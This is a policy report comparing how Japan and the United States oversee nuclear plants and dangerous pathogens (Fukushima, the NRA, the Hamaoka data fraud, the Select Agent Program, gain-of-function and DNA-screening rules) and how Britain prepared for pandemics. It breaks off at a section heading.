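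The criticism applies more strongly to the Energy Department, which now promotes new reactors, approves some of them and supplies the safety evidence for their commercial licences. Japan combined similar roles in one ministry until the Fukushima accident of 2011. The remaining safeguard is the NRC's own review, which depends on staff who can recognise what another agency's tests left out. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the NRC was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

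## Nuclear power in Japan: a regulator inside the promoting ministry

Until 2012, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, two roles that the US Congress had separated in 1974. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created within METI in 2001, licensed and inspected the reactors. Its officials were mostly METI staff, whose next posting might be in an office that promoted nuclear power.

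The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a panel of five experts in the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guides and checked NISA's reviews of new reactors. Its role was advisory, and it could not give orders to power companies. The science ministry organised radiation monitoring, ran the computer system that forecast where a radioactive release would travel, and kept the records of nuclear material that international inspectors check for diversion to weapons. The police and coast guard protected plants against attack. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which also drew up plans for expanding nuclear power, advised on security policy.

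### The tsunami estimate of 2008

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on the north-eastern coast, for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and in 2002 raised that figure to 5.7 metres. The same year a government earthquake panel warned that a great tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off that coast, including stretches where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tested this by modelling an 1896 earthquake as if it had struck further south. According to Japan Press (2011), a news service linked to the Japanese Communist Party, the engineers calculated a tsunami of 8.4 to 15.7 metres. Four of the plant's six reactors (1 to 4) stood 10 metres above the sea, and most of their emergency generators were in basements.

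Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, learned of the result in June 2008 and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its method for estimating tsunamis. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, knew by June 2010. The board never discussed it, according to a news report reposted as *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). NISA received the result on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. NISA says it told TEPCO to act quickly, but TEPCO denies this. "There is absolutely nothing you can do in four days," Hideyuki Hirakawa, a governance expert at Osaka University, said in an Associated Press story carried by The Hindu.

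NISA had earlier warnings too. In 2009 a geologist on one of its review panels asked why TEPCO had disregarded the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had gone far inland near the plant. But an agency official told reporters that NISA had begun to scrutinise tsunami dangers seriously only in late 2010 (Lincoln Daily News, 2011).

TEPCO argued in its defence that the calculation was a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of the wave's source (as reported in Nuclear Engineering International, *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*). The company had also dug for Jogan sediment and found none in the south of the prefecture, according to the timeline it published in August 2011 (TEPCO, 2011).

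The earthquake panel had put the chance of such an earthquake on any one stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year, so a manager who waited three years for better science had a more than 99% chance of seeing no such earthquake there in that time. Waiting made some sense for a sea wall, which takes years to build and has to be the right height, but much less for generators in basements, since TEPCO could have moved some of them uphill or fitted watertight doors without knowing the exact height of the wave.

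World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* reports the company's third upward revision of its estimate, which put the tsunami of 11 March 2011 at about 14 metres. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state did not owe evacuees damages. The majority reasoned that a wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought the state should have required watertight buildings as well.

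### The first days of the accident

The earthquake cut the plant's outside power at 2.46 p.m., and the tsunami flooded the generators about 50 minutes later. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down over the following days.

Under Japan's emergency manual, national, prefectural and company staff would meet at an off-site centre, about five kilometres from the plant, to pool radiation readings and organise evacuations. The earthquake knocked out the centre's power and communications, and the building had no filters to keep out radioactive dust. Officials left on 15 March for the prefectural government's offices, about 60 kilometres away. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) of the cabinet's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations found that the manual had no plan for losing the centre. NISA staff in Tokyo also failed to get Prime Minister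 Naoto Kan to delegate his legal powers to the local team. The team repeatedly asked about the progress of the paperwork, then made decisions as if it had the powers.

In Tokyo, senior officials from each ministry gathered in a crisis centre in the basement of the prime minister's office. Kan and a few ministers made many of the important decisions on the fifth floor instead, with the NSC's chairman and senior people from NISA and TEPCO. On 12 March they ordered an evacuation around a second TEPCO plant, Fukushima Daini, without information about the state of its reactors, which were comparatively stable. Hardly anyone at METI's emergency centre knew that TEPCO's head office had a video link to Fukushima Daiichi, and NISA sent nobody to the head office to watch it.

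That evening Kan asked whether pumping seawater into reactor 1 could restart a nuclear chain reaction. The NSC's chairman did not rule it out, and none of the other experts in the room gave him a proper answer. Takekuro, TEPCO's representative there, telephoned the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, and pressed him to stop the pumping. Yoshida pretended to agree and kept the water flowing.

The Investigation Committee thought that Kan should have left such choices to the operator unless its response was plainly inadequate. It also acknowledged that he had stepped in because the off-site centre had failed, information was not reaching him, and the NSC was advising him badly. On the first evening, NISA's director-general asked Kan to declare a nuclear emergency but could not answer his questions about the reactors or the law. Kan left for a meeting of party leaders and approved the declaration only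 when he came back, more than an hour after the request.

The radiation forecasts failed the evacuees for a different reason. The forecasting system, SPEEDI, normally used data on the release from instruments at the plant, and those data had stopped. Technicians could still assume a release of one unit an hour and forecast which way the wind would carry the plume, though not the doses. But most of the responsible officials believed the system was useless for evacuation without the plant data, and nobody had settled who should use or publish the forecasts if the off-site centre was out of action. Many residents of the town of Namie took shelter to the north-west, where the heaviest fallout came down. The committee concluded that the forecasts could have helped towns choose a better time or direction to leave. In 2014, however, Japan's present regulator decided to base evacuations on plant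 conditions and measured radiation instead of forecasts, because nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will release its contents.

A similar responsibility gap affected the distribution of iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid. On 13 March the NSC faxed METI's emergency centre to recommend the tablets for people whose contamination exceeded a set level. An NSC liaison officer received the fax, but the advice never reached the local team. The NSC suspected that the official order would omit its advice but did nothing more, on the grounds that it was only an advisory body. The town of Miharu distributed tablets on its own authority and refused to take them back when a prefectural official objected.

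### Capture or culture

The cabinet's committee interviewed 772 people and concentrated on plans, training and organisation. It criticised NISA only mildly, finding it difficult to say that the agency had sufficiently fulfilled its role. Japan's parliament chartered a second inquiry, which reported the same month and was much harsher. It held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

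There is good evidence that NISA's conflict of interest changed decisions. In 2006 the NSC considered an international standard under which the people nearest a plant evacuate before any radiation escapes. NISA objected that the change would unsettle residents, and the NSC left the standard out of its guide. NISA also learned of measures the United States had introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for cooling a reactor when an attack has destroyed its power and controls, but it did not pass them on to the power companies. Portable pumps and batteries bought to prepare for a terrorist attack would have been just as useful after a tsunami.

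The NSC was also a weak safeguard. In the early 1990s, when it studied whether plants should be able to survive a long loss of power, it asked the companies to draft the reasons for not requiring this. Landau's case for overlapping bodies did not apply here, because both bodies took their reasoning from the industry.

The parliamentary commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a broader, cultural explanation. In his message at the front of the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, he called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that was "Made in Japan". He traced its causes to reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority and "groupism", and suggested that other Japanese in the same posts might well have done the same. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that if culture explains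 what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

Curtis was right, as Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa plant shows. It was closer to the epicentre, but the company had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. Tohoku's managers shared TEPCO's national culture. They also had the same regulator, so NISA's place inside METI cannot fully explain the accident. TEPCO's managers made the choice, and NISA's position helps to explain why nobody corrected it.

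### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In September 2012 the government replaced NISA and the NSC with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with parliament's consent. Most of its first staff came from NISA, but the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

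| Task | Before the accident | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and inspecting reactors | NISA, with a second review by the NSC | NRA |
| Setting security rules for plants | NISA, with advice from the Atomic Energy Commission | NRA |
| Guarding plants | Company guards, police and coast guard | The same |
| Accounting for nuclear material | Science ministry | NRA |
| Coordinating radiation monitoring | Science ministry | NRA |
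| Planning evacuations | Prefectures and towns, to about 10 km | Prefectures and towns, to about 30 km, with Cabinet Office help |

The reform also let the NRA apply new standards to old plants, a power known as backfitting. Before 2011, NISA could usually only ask companies to re-examine existing reactors against newer knowledge. Since July 2013, every reactor has had to pass a review against new rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents before restarting.

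Unlike the American regulator, the NRA does not judge evacuation plans when it licenses a plant. In 2021, a court in Mito barred the restart of the Tokai 2 reactor because most of the surrounding towns had no adequate plan. Companies also wait for the governor's consent, by custom rather than law. Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world's biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima* reports that in a survey by Niigata prefecture, 60% of residents did not think the conditions for restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant had been met. The governor approved the restart the next month, after TEPCO had promised the prefecture 100 billion yen and the national government had agreed to pay for evacuation roads.

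### Refusals and restarts

In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the NRA's first refusal under the 2013 rules. It had earlier suspended the review after finding that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock samples. NISA would probably not have closed a working reactor, in operation since 1987, in this way.

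The NRA has also used its security powers against a plant that had passed its safety review. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because an employee had entered the control room using a colleague's pass and intruder detectors had stayed broken. The ban lasted until December 2023. TEPCO restarted the plant's reactor 6 on 21 January 2026, the company's first restart since the accident and the country's fifteenth (The Japan News, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay*, 2026). An alarm in the control-rod system interrupted the start-up within hours, and TEPCO began again on 9 February, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda (2026).

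The NRA has been less steady about protection from terrorism. Its rules require a separate facility from which staff can cool a reactor after an attack such as an aircraft impact, and give companies five years from the approval of a plant's modification plan to build it. In 2020 the first reactor to miss its deadline had to shut down. By February 2026, 11 of 12 reactors had missed theirs, according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026), and the NRA decided to reconsider the five-year period. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said that a regulator should not enforce rules that companies cannot follow however hard they try, and that the review was not deregulation. The fact that almost every reactor missed the deadline suggests that it was unrealistic, but companies will also learn from an extension that they can get a rule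 changed if enough of them fail to meet it.

METI has regained some of the power it lost. The 2012 reform limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years. A 2023 law gave METI the decision on extensions and let companies exclude time shut down for safety reviews from the limit. The NRA accepted the change by four votes to one and keeps the power to check ageing reactors at least every ten years. In February 2025 the cabinet dropped its aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power and called for maximum use of existing plants. In July 2026 it announced a policy of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

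### Hamaoka

Chubu Electric Power had applied to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, which stands in the area where seismologists expect a great earthquake. Chubu told the NRA that it had calculated the strongest shaking the reactors must withstand by simulating 20 sets of seismic waves and choosing the one closest to the average. But its staff had picked the wave they wanted and then found 19 others to put around it, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). If a fair set of simulations would average 1,200 on some scale of shaking, for example, a company that wanted 1,000 could choose a wave of 1,000 and add 19 that also average about 1,000. The chosen wave would then look representative to anyone who saw only those 20.

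The NRA broadly approved Chubu's figure for earthquake shaking in September 2023 (The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026). It began to investigate only in February 2025, after a tip from a whistleblower, and suspended the review after the company admitted the fabrication that December (Associated Press' *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data*, 2026). Although the NRA was independent of METI, it still had to check the company's account using data the company supplied, as officials had at Three Mile Island. The NRA could partly fix this by demanding every simulation a company runs, or by running some itself, which would take more specialists.

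A panel of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other misconduct. Workers had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu withdrew its restart applications, and its president and chairman resigned. On 1 December, Japanese media reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of its four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year, according to the Xinhua journalist 张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*.

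## Dangerous pathogens in the United States: health, farm and police agencies

In the United States, health, farm and police agencies share oversight of dangerous pathogens, and the bodies that pay for research oversee many of the riskiest experiments. No single agency regulates pathogens the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial reactors.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as preventing accidents, such as a worker's infection or a leak through a faulty filter, and biosecurity as preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. It defines dual-use research as legitimate work whose results someone could misuse, such as an experiment that shows how a bird flu virus could spread between mammals.

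| Concern | Main federal bodies |
|---|---|
| Biosafety | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), for institutions it funds; the Federal Select Agent Program, for listed pathogens and toxins |
| Biosecurity | The Federal Select Agent Program, with the FBI |
| Dual-use research | Whichever agency funds the work, most often NIH |

These concerns overlap because an engineered virus could escape by accident or be stolen by an employee. Once people outside the laboratory fall ill, public health agencies take charge of the response, as they would in a natural outbreak.

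### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. At the time, a laboratory had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) only if it shipped or received certain pathogens, so the government had no full list of the places that kept anthrax. Congress soon barred several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from handling those pathogens. A 2002 law then required laboratories to register before keeping any of them.

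The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had helped with the investigation. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the mailed spores resembled those in a flask in Ivins's care, but that the science alone could not prove where they came from.

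If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, then the attacker already had permission to work with anthrax, and a search for criminal convictions would probably not have stopped him. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists concluded that Ivins's history of mental illness should have disqualified him, and that the army could have found that history in his medical records.

### How the Select Agent Program works

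The CDC and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. A university that wanted to study live anthrax bacteria would go through these steps.

1. The university checks the list of select agents. It names more than 60 viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, and the two departments review it at least every two years. Anthrax also belongs to a shorter list, called Tier 1, which carries stricter security rules.
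2. It registers, naming a responsible official and submitting plans for safety, security and emergencies. The CDC handles agents that mainly threaten people, and APHIS those that threaten livestock or plants. Anthrax threatens both people and livestock, so the university can register with either.
3. The FBI checks everyone who would have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, and repeats the check at least every three years. For Tier 1 agents the university must also judge whether each person is trustworthy and keep watching for changes, a rule that bears directly on the Ivins case.
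4. Inspectors visit before the programme grants or renews a registration, and may arrive unannounced. In 2024 they carried out 196 inspections, of which the CDC did 119, APHIS 24 and the two together 53, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*.
5. The university needs permission each time it sends or receives the bacteria.
6. It must report any theft, loss or release at once and file a written account within seven days. The programme passes suspicious cases to the FBI, and the two departments report the year's total to Congress.

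The Federal Select Agent Program says that no incident reported in 2024 posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. Between 2004 and 2010, when about 10,000 people had approved access in an average year, laboratories reported eleven infections, none of which was fatal or spread to another person. That is roughly one infection a year for every 6,400 people with access. This record is good evidence about everyday safety but weak evidence about the chance of an escape that starts an epidemic.

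The number of reports rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, which could mean that laboratories had become more careless or more willing to report.

### The accidents of 2014 and 2015

In June 2014, staff at a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical method meant for less hardy species. They saw no growth after 24 hours and sent samples to colleagues who worked with less protection. A week later they found bacteria growing. The CDC estimated that about 75 of its staff might have breathed in spores, though none fell ill.

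More lapses came to light in July. The CDC's influenza laboratory had sent an Agriculture Department laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with deadly H5N1 bird flu. Staff at the influenza laboratory had known of the mistake for six weeks before CDC leaders heard of it. NIH found decades-old vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration storage room on the NIH campus.

The CDC halted shipments of its most hazardous biological materials on 11 July, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. CDC director Tom Frieden said that the "culture of laboratory safety needs to improve" (quoted in Muoio, 2016, *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015*).

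The largest failure was at an army site, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Staff there treated anthrax spores with radiation to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for use in developing tests and equipment. In May 2015 a private company found live spores in one of these samples. The Defense Department then discovered that Dugway had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over 12 years, according to GAO. Again, nobody fell ill.

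Part of the problem was that staff could test only a fraction of each batch for survivors. If 20 live spores remain in a vial and staff test a twentieth of its contents, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the tested portion contains none of them and the vial passes. The rules on select agents also did not apply to dead material. Once Dugway's staff declared the spores dead, they could post them without permission from the select agent programme, and nobody outside the army had to check.

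GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reported that it was unknown how often laboratories had failed to kill pathogens they believed dead between 2003 and 2015, partly because incident forms did not require them to identify such failures. In 2017 the Federal Select Agent Program began requiring laboratories to prove that their methods of killing pathogens work.

### The 2017 audit

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (October 2017) concluded that the Select Agent Program was "not structurally independent" of all the laboratories it oversaw. The CDC and APHIS ran the programme, and both owned laboratories registered with it. They had set up some protections, such as having APHIS lead the inspections of CDC laboratories, but had not assessed whether these worked or what risks the structure posed. ASIS International's *Containment Strategies* (2018) noted that in Britain, by contrast,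 an independent agency, the Health and Safety Executive, oversees laboratories that handle pathogens.

The auditors also complained that the programme had not worked out which activities were most dangerous, so it could not be sure its inspectors concentrated on them. They said it had too few staff, and its two halves had no joint workforce plan. It also paid too much attention to physical security and too little to accidents, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. needs to improve oversight of labs handling dangerous pathogens*.

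That last complaint reverses the usual pattern, in which everyday incidents draw attention away from rare disasters. Congress created the programme after an attack, and preventing theft took up effort that inspectors might have spent on faulty procedures, which caused both of the large anthrax accidents.

GAO made 11 recommendations. The health and agriculture departments agreed with them and described steps they had taken or planned, but kept the joint structure. The audit did not show that the CDC or APHIS had been lenient with its own laboratories, and the conflict of interest cannot explain what happened at Dugway, which belonged to the army.

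### Outside the list and outside federal funding

The select agent list names specific organisms, so it covers only dangers that someone has already recognised. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on it, although some laboratory-made hybrids of that virus are. In 2018 a Canadian team funded by a private company described how it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post. The same experiment in a privately funded American laboratory would have involved no select agent and no federal grant.

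Federal biosafety oversight also depends on funding. NIH's biosafety rules bind institutions that accept NIH support, but a company that takes none can ignore them. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The building held an unlicensed private laboratory with nearly a thousand mice and vials labelled with the names of infectious agents. The CDC found no select agents there, and a House committee later criticised the agency for declining to test the vials.

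Nobody was responsible for spotting the wider pattern either. The number of high-security laboratories had grown since the 1990s because individual agencies had money for them and needed them for their missions. In 2014, Safety+Health reported GAO's finding that no federal body was in charge of planning or overseeing the laboratories as a whole.

### Why research funders oversee the riskiest experiments

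NIH became a safety overseer almost by accident. When scientists learned to splice DNA from one species into another in the 1970s, many worried about what they might create. NIH issued guidelines for the work in 1976. The agency didn't need a new law, because it could make the guidelines a condition of its grants. It also had scientists who understood the experiments. Each institution set up a biosafety committee to review its own projects, and most of that arrangement survives.

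Oversight of dual-use research developed in the same way. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A federal advisory board first asked journals to withhold the methods, then relented. In 2012 the government told funding agencies to look for certain kinds of experiment on 15 named agents, and a 2014 policy gave universities their own oversight duties. A 2017 policy required a special review of proposals to create or use more dangerous versions of pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

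NIH's conflict of interest resembles the dual mandate that Congress removed from nuclear power in 1974. NIH exists to support discoveries, and its reputation depends on the research it funds. Under the 2017 policy, its staff also decided which proposals a health department committee would see for the extra review, and they sent only a handful. That might be because few proposals were dangerous or because NIH read the definition narrowly. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because much of the process was confidential.

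In May 2024 the White House merged the earlier policies into one that was to take effect a year later. Scientists and their institutions would identify risky projects, and the funding agency or its parent department would decide on them. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and places substantial new burdens on researchers and their committees.

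### Executive Order 14292

Universities had prepared to follow the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Many scientists use it to study how viruses evolve or to design vaccines, but the order targeted work that makes a pathogen more dangerous.

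NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese magazine 科技导报 (2026). The replacement policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It abandons the list, so any biological agent can fall under the ban if an experiment has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or drugs, changing the species it infects, and reviving an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use.

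Suppose a scientist wants to alter a flu virus to learn how it attaches to human cells. Before applying for federal money, she must state in writing whether the work might produce a banned outcome. If it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her university weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous. The funding agency sends the case to a single government-wide review body, which should answer within 90 days. If the agency then pays for the work, the committee checks it every year. If the experiment begins to produce a banned outcome, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such a result, she can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

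The "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, officials may sit on it, and it only makes recommendations to the agencies. It does have some useful safeguards. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, police and intelligence agencies can contribute information, and it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work carries no such risk. Having one body for all agencies should also make it harder for any single funder to interpret the rules narrowly.

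The policy largely excludes private research. A university that takes federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. In a footnote, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law. The policy also does not change the Select Agent Program's rules, so a project on a listed pathogen may need approval under both systems.

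Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the policy's broad categories because no list can anticipate everything biologists will create. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage all research into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

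Gronvall's worry is plausible because a scientist who wrongly calls a project safe may lose years of funding, and she can avoid that risk by choosing another subject. She has good reason to do so if the wording doesn't make clear in advance which projects count as safe. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria, which would reduce the problem.

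The agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Neither appeared to be public by late November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects paused until both are in place.

NIH's rules on everyday laboratory safety cover only work with artificially combined or synthetic genetic material. An NIH draft from August 2026 would extend them to natural pathogens and other biological hazards, according to the agency's *Request for Comment* (2026). A laboratory that collects a dangerous germ from nature would then face the same basic safety system as one that engineers a new germ. The rules would still bind only institutions that NIH supports, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026).

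### Orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who cannot steal a pathogen might try to build it. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer submits, and benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own. A careful supplier compares each order with sequences linked to known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

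For years, suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. Gammack, who writes from inside the industry, argues for compulsory rules in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from one that doesn't. Comparing orders with known pathogens may also miss a sequence that someone has redesigned with AI while keeping its harmful function.

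A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. Executive Order 14292 gave the White House 90 days to replace the framework, but the replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, suppliers were to begin screening sequences on 13 October 2026 by what they do, rather than by how closely they resemble listed pathogens. Less than two weeks before that date, the promised guidance had not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

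The new national policy, issued on 5 November, requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. A certified supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. New benchtop machines must not run jobs unless an approved screening system has authorised them, except for some limited offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

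Several organizations again share the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, writes the standards and tests the screening systems. The FBI and other federal authorities receive reports of suspicious orders. Research funders impose penalties, including loss of grants. NIST's duties depend on "the availability of funding", which the policy does not provide.

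Biosecurity specialists gave the policy qualified praise (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that it would make misuse harder, but worried that a determined attacker could split an order among several suppliers. Gronvall pointed out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. It also covers only buyers with federal funding, so a supplier whose customers are all private has little reason to pay for screening.

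Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The Senate's version, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, whoever pays. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that such a rule could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers.

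### A single biosafety and biosecurity agency

Some critics would take oversight away from the funders. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told a Senate subcommittee in 2022 that a single independent agency that neither performs nor funds research should oversee this work. He offered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. Senator Rand Paul's narrower Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create an independent board that could stop federal agencies from funding high-risk research.

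A single agency could take responsibility for risks that no current agency clearly covers, such as the Reedley laboratory, and recognize when a minor accident in one place should change the rules everywhere. If Congress gave it legal powers, it could also inspect private laboratories, which NIH cannot do through grant conditions. Its reviewers would have no stake in the research they judged.

Scientists who oppose the idea fear that it would slow work on vaccines and outbreaks. A 90-day review is short compared with a research grant but long in the first weeks of an epidemic, so the July 2026 policy allows emergency reviews within 30 days. The pause that began in 2025 is a stronger example of the delays they fear, because it affected tuberculosis projects and lasted more than a year while officials wrote the rules.

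They also fear losing expertise. A specialist in foot-and-mouth disease may not be a good judge of an Ebola laboratory, and the people who understand new techniques are often the ones who use them. A separate agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts that left the Select Agent Program short of inspectors. Japan's new nuclear regulator had to take most of its first staff from the agency it replaced.

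The evidence for independent oversight is strongest for decisions about which experiments to fund, because NIH both wanted the results and chose which proposals got a closer look. The evidence for a general merger is weaker, since an agency that combined biosafety and biosecurity could repeat the imbalance GAO found in 2017, when guards and locks received more attention than laboratory technique. Much of the benefit expected from an independent agency would come from a law covering private laboratories and DNA suppliers, which Congress could pass without transferring inspectors to a new agency.

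S. 3741 would order an assessment of all federal biosecurity powers and a plan to streamline them, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The executive branch could carry out that plan only within existing law, so creating a new agency with power over private laboratories would take another act of Congress.

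## Pandemic preparedness in Britain and the United States

In 2019, Britain and the United States both gave their health ministries the main responsibility for preparing for a pandemic. The Global Health Security Index, published that October, ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for preparedness. American deaths from Covid-19 passed one million in May 2022, and by June 2023 British officials had counted more than 225,000 deaths.

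### Why a health ministry had the job

In Britain, local emergency services deal with most emergencies. For larger ones, the government assigns each risk on its classified national list to a lead department, which must plan for it and manage it if it happens. The transport ministry is responsible for rail accidents, the environment ministry for floods, and the Department of Health and Social Care for pandemics.

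The reasoning is that the ministry that deals with a subject every day knows it best and has the right contacts. The health ministry seems the natural choice for pandemics because doctors see the first cases, hospitals handle the surge in patients, and most of the expert committees on infectious disease already report to health officials.

But measures against a pandemic can close schools, borders and businesses, which the health department does not run. Hallett (2024), the judge who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19, gives an example in *Module 1 report*. If health officials wanted to build screening facilities at the border, they would need the Home Office to do it, and the trade and foreign ministries might reasonably object. The Treasury might also object to a plan that depended on paying people to stay at home, and the health department could not overrule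 any of these ministries.

That probably helps explain why the department planned mainly for what it controlled. British plans covered treating the sick and managing the dead, largely on the assumption that nobody could stop the disease from spreading. Emma Reed, the official in charge of the department's emergency preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

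The Civil Contingencies Secretariat was a coordinating body in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It ran the national risk assessment and the government's crisis meetings, but it was not in charge of other departments' preparations. Its former director, Katharine Hammond, said that the centre of government had historically spent more time on malicious threats than on natural hazards, perhaps because attacks seemed more alarming and easier to prevent.

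For some years a committee of ministers made up for the secretariat's lack of authority. David Cameron's government created it after 2010 to oversee planning for all kinds of emergencies, and Oliver Letwin, a cabinet minister close to Cameron, chaired it in his absence. The committee last met in February 2017, and the government formally abolished it in July 2019. When Covid-19 arrived six months later, no group of ministers was overseeing preparations across the government.

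### A plan for influenza

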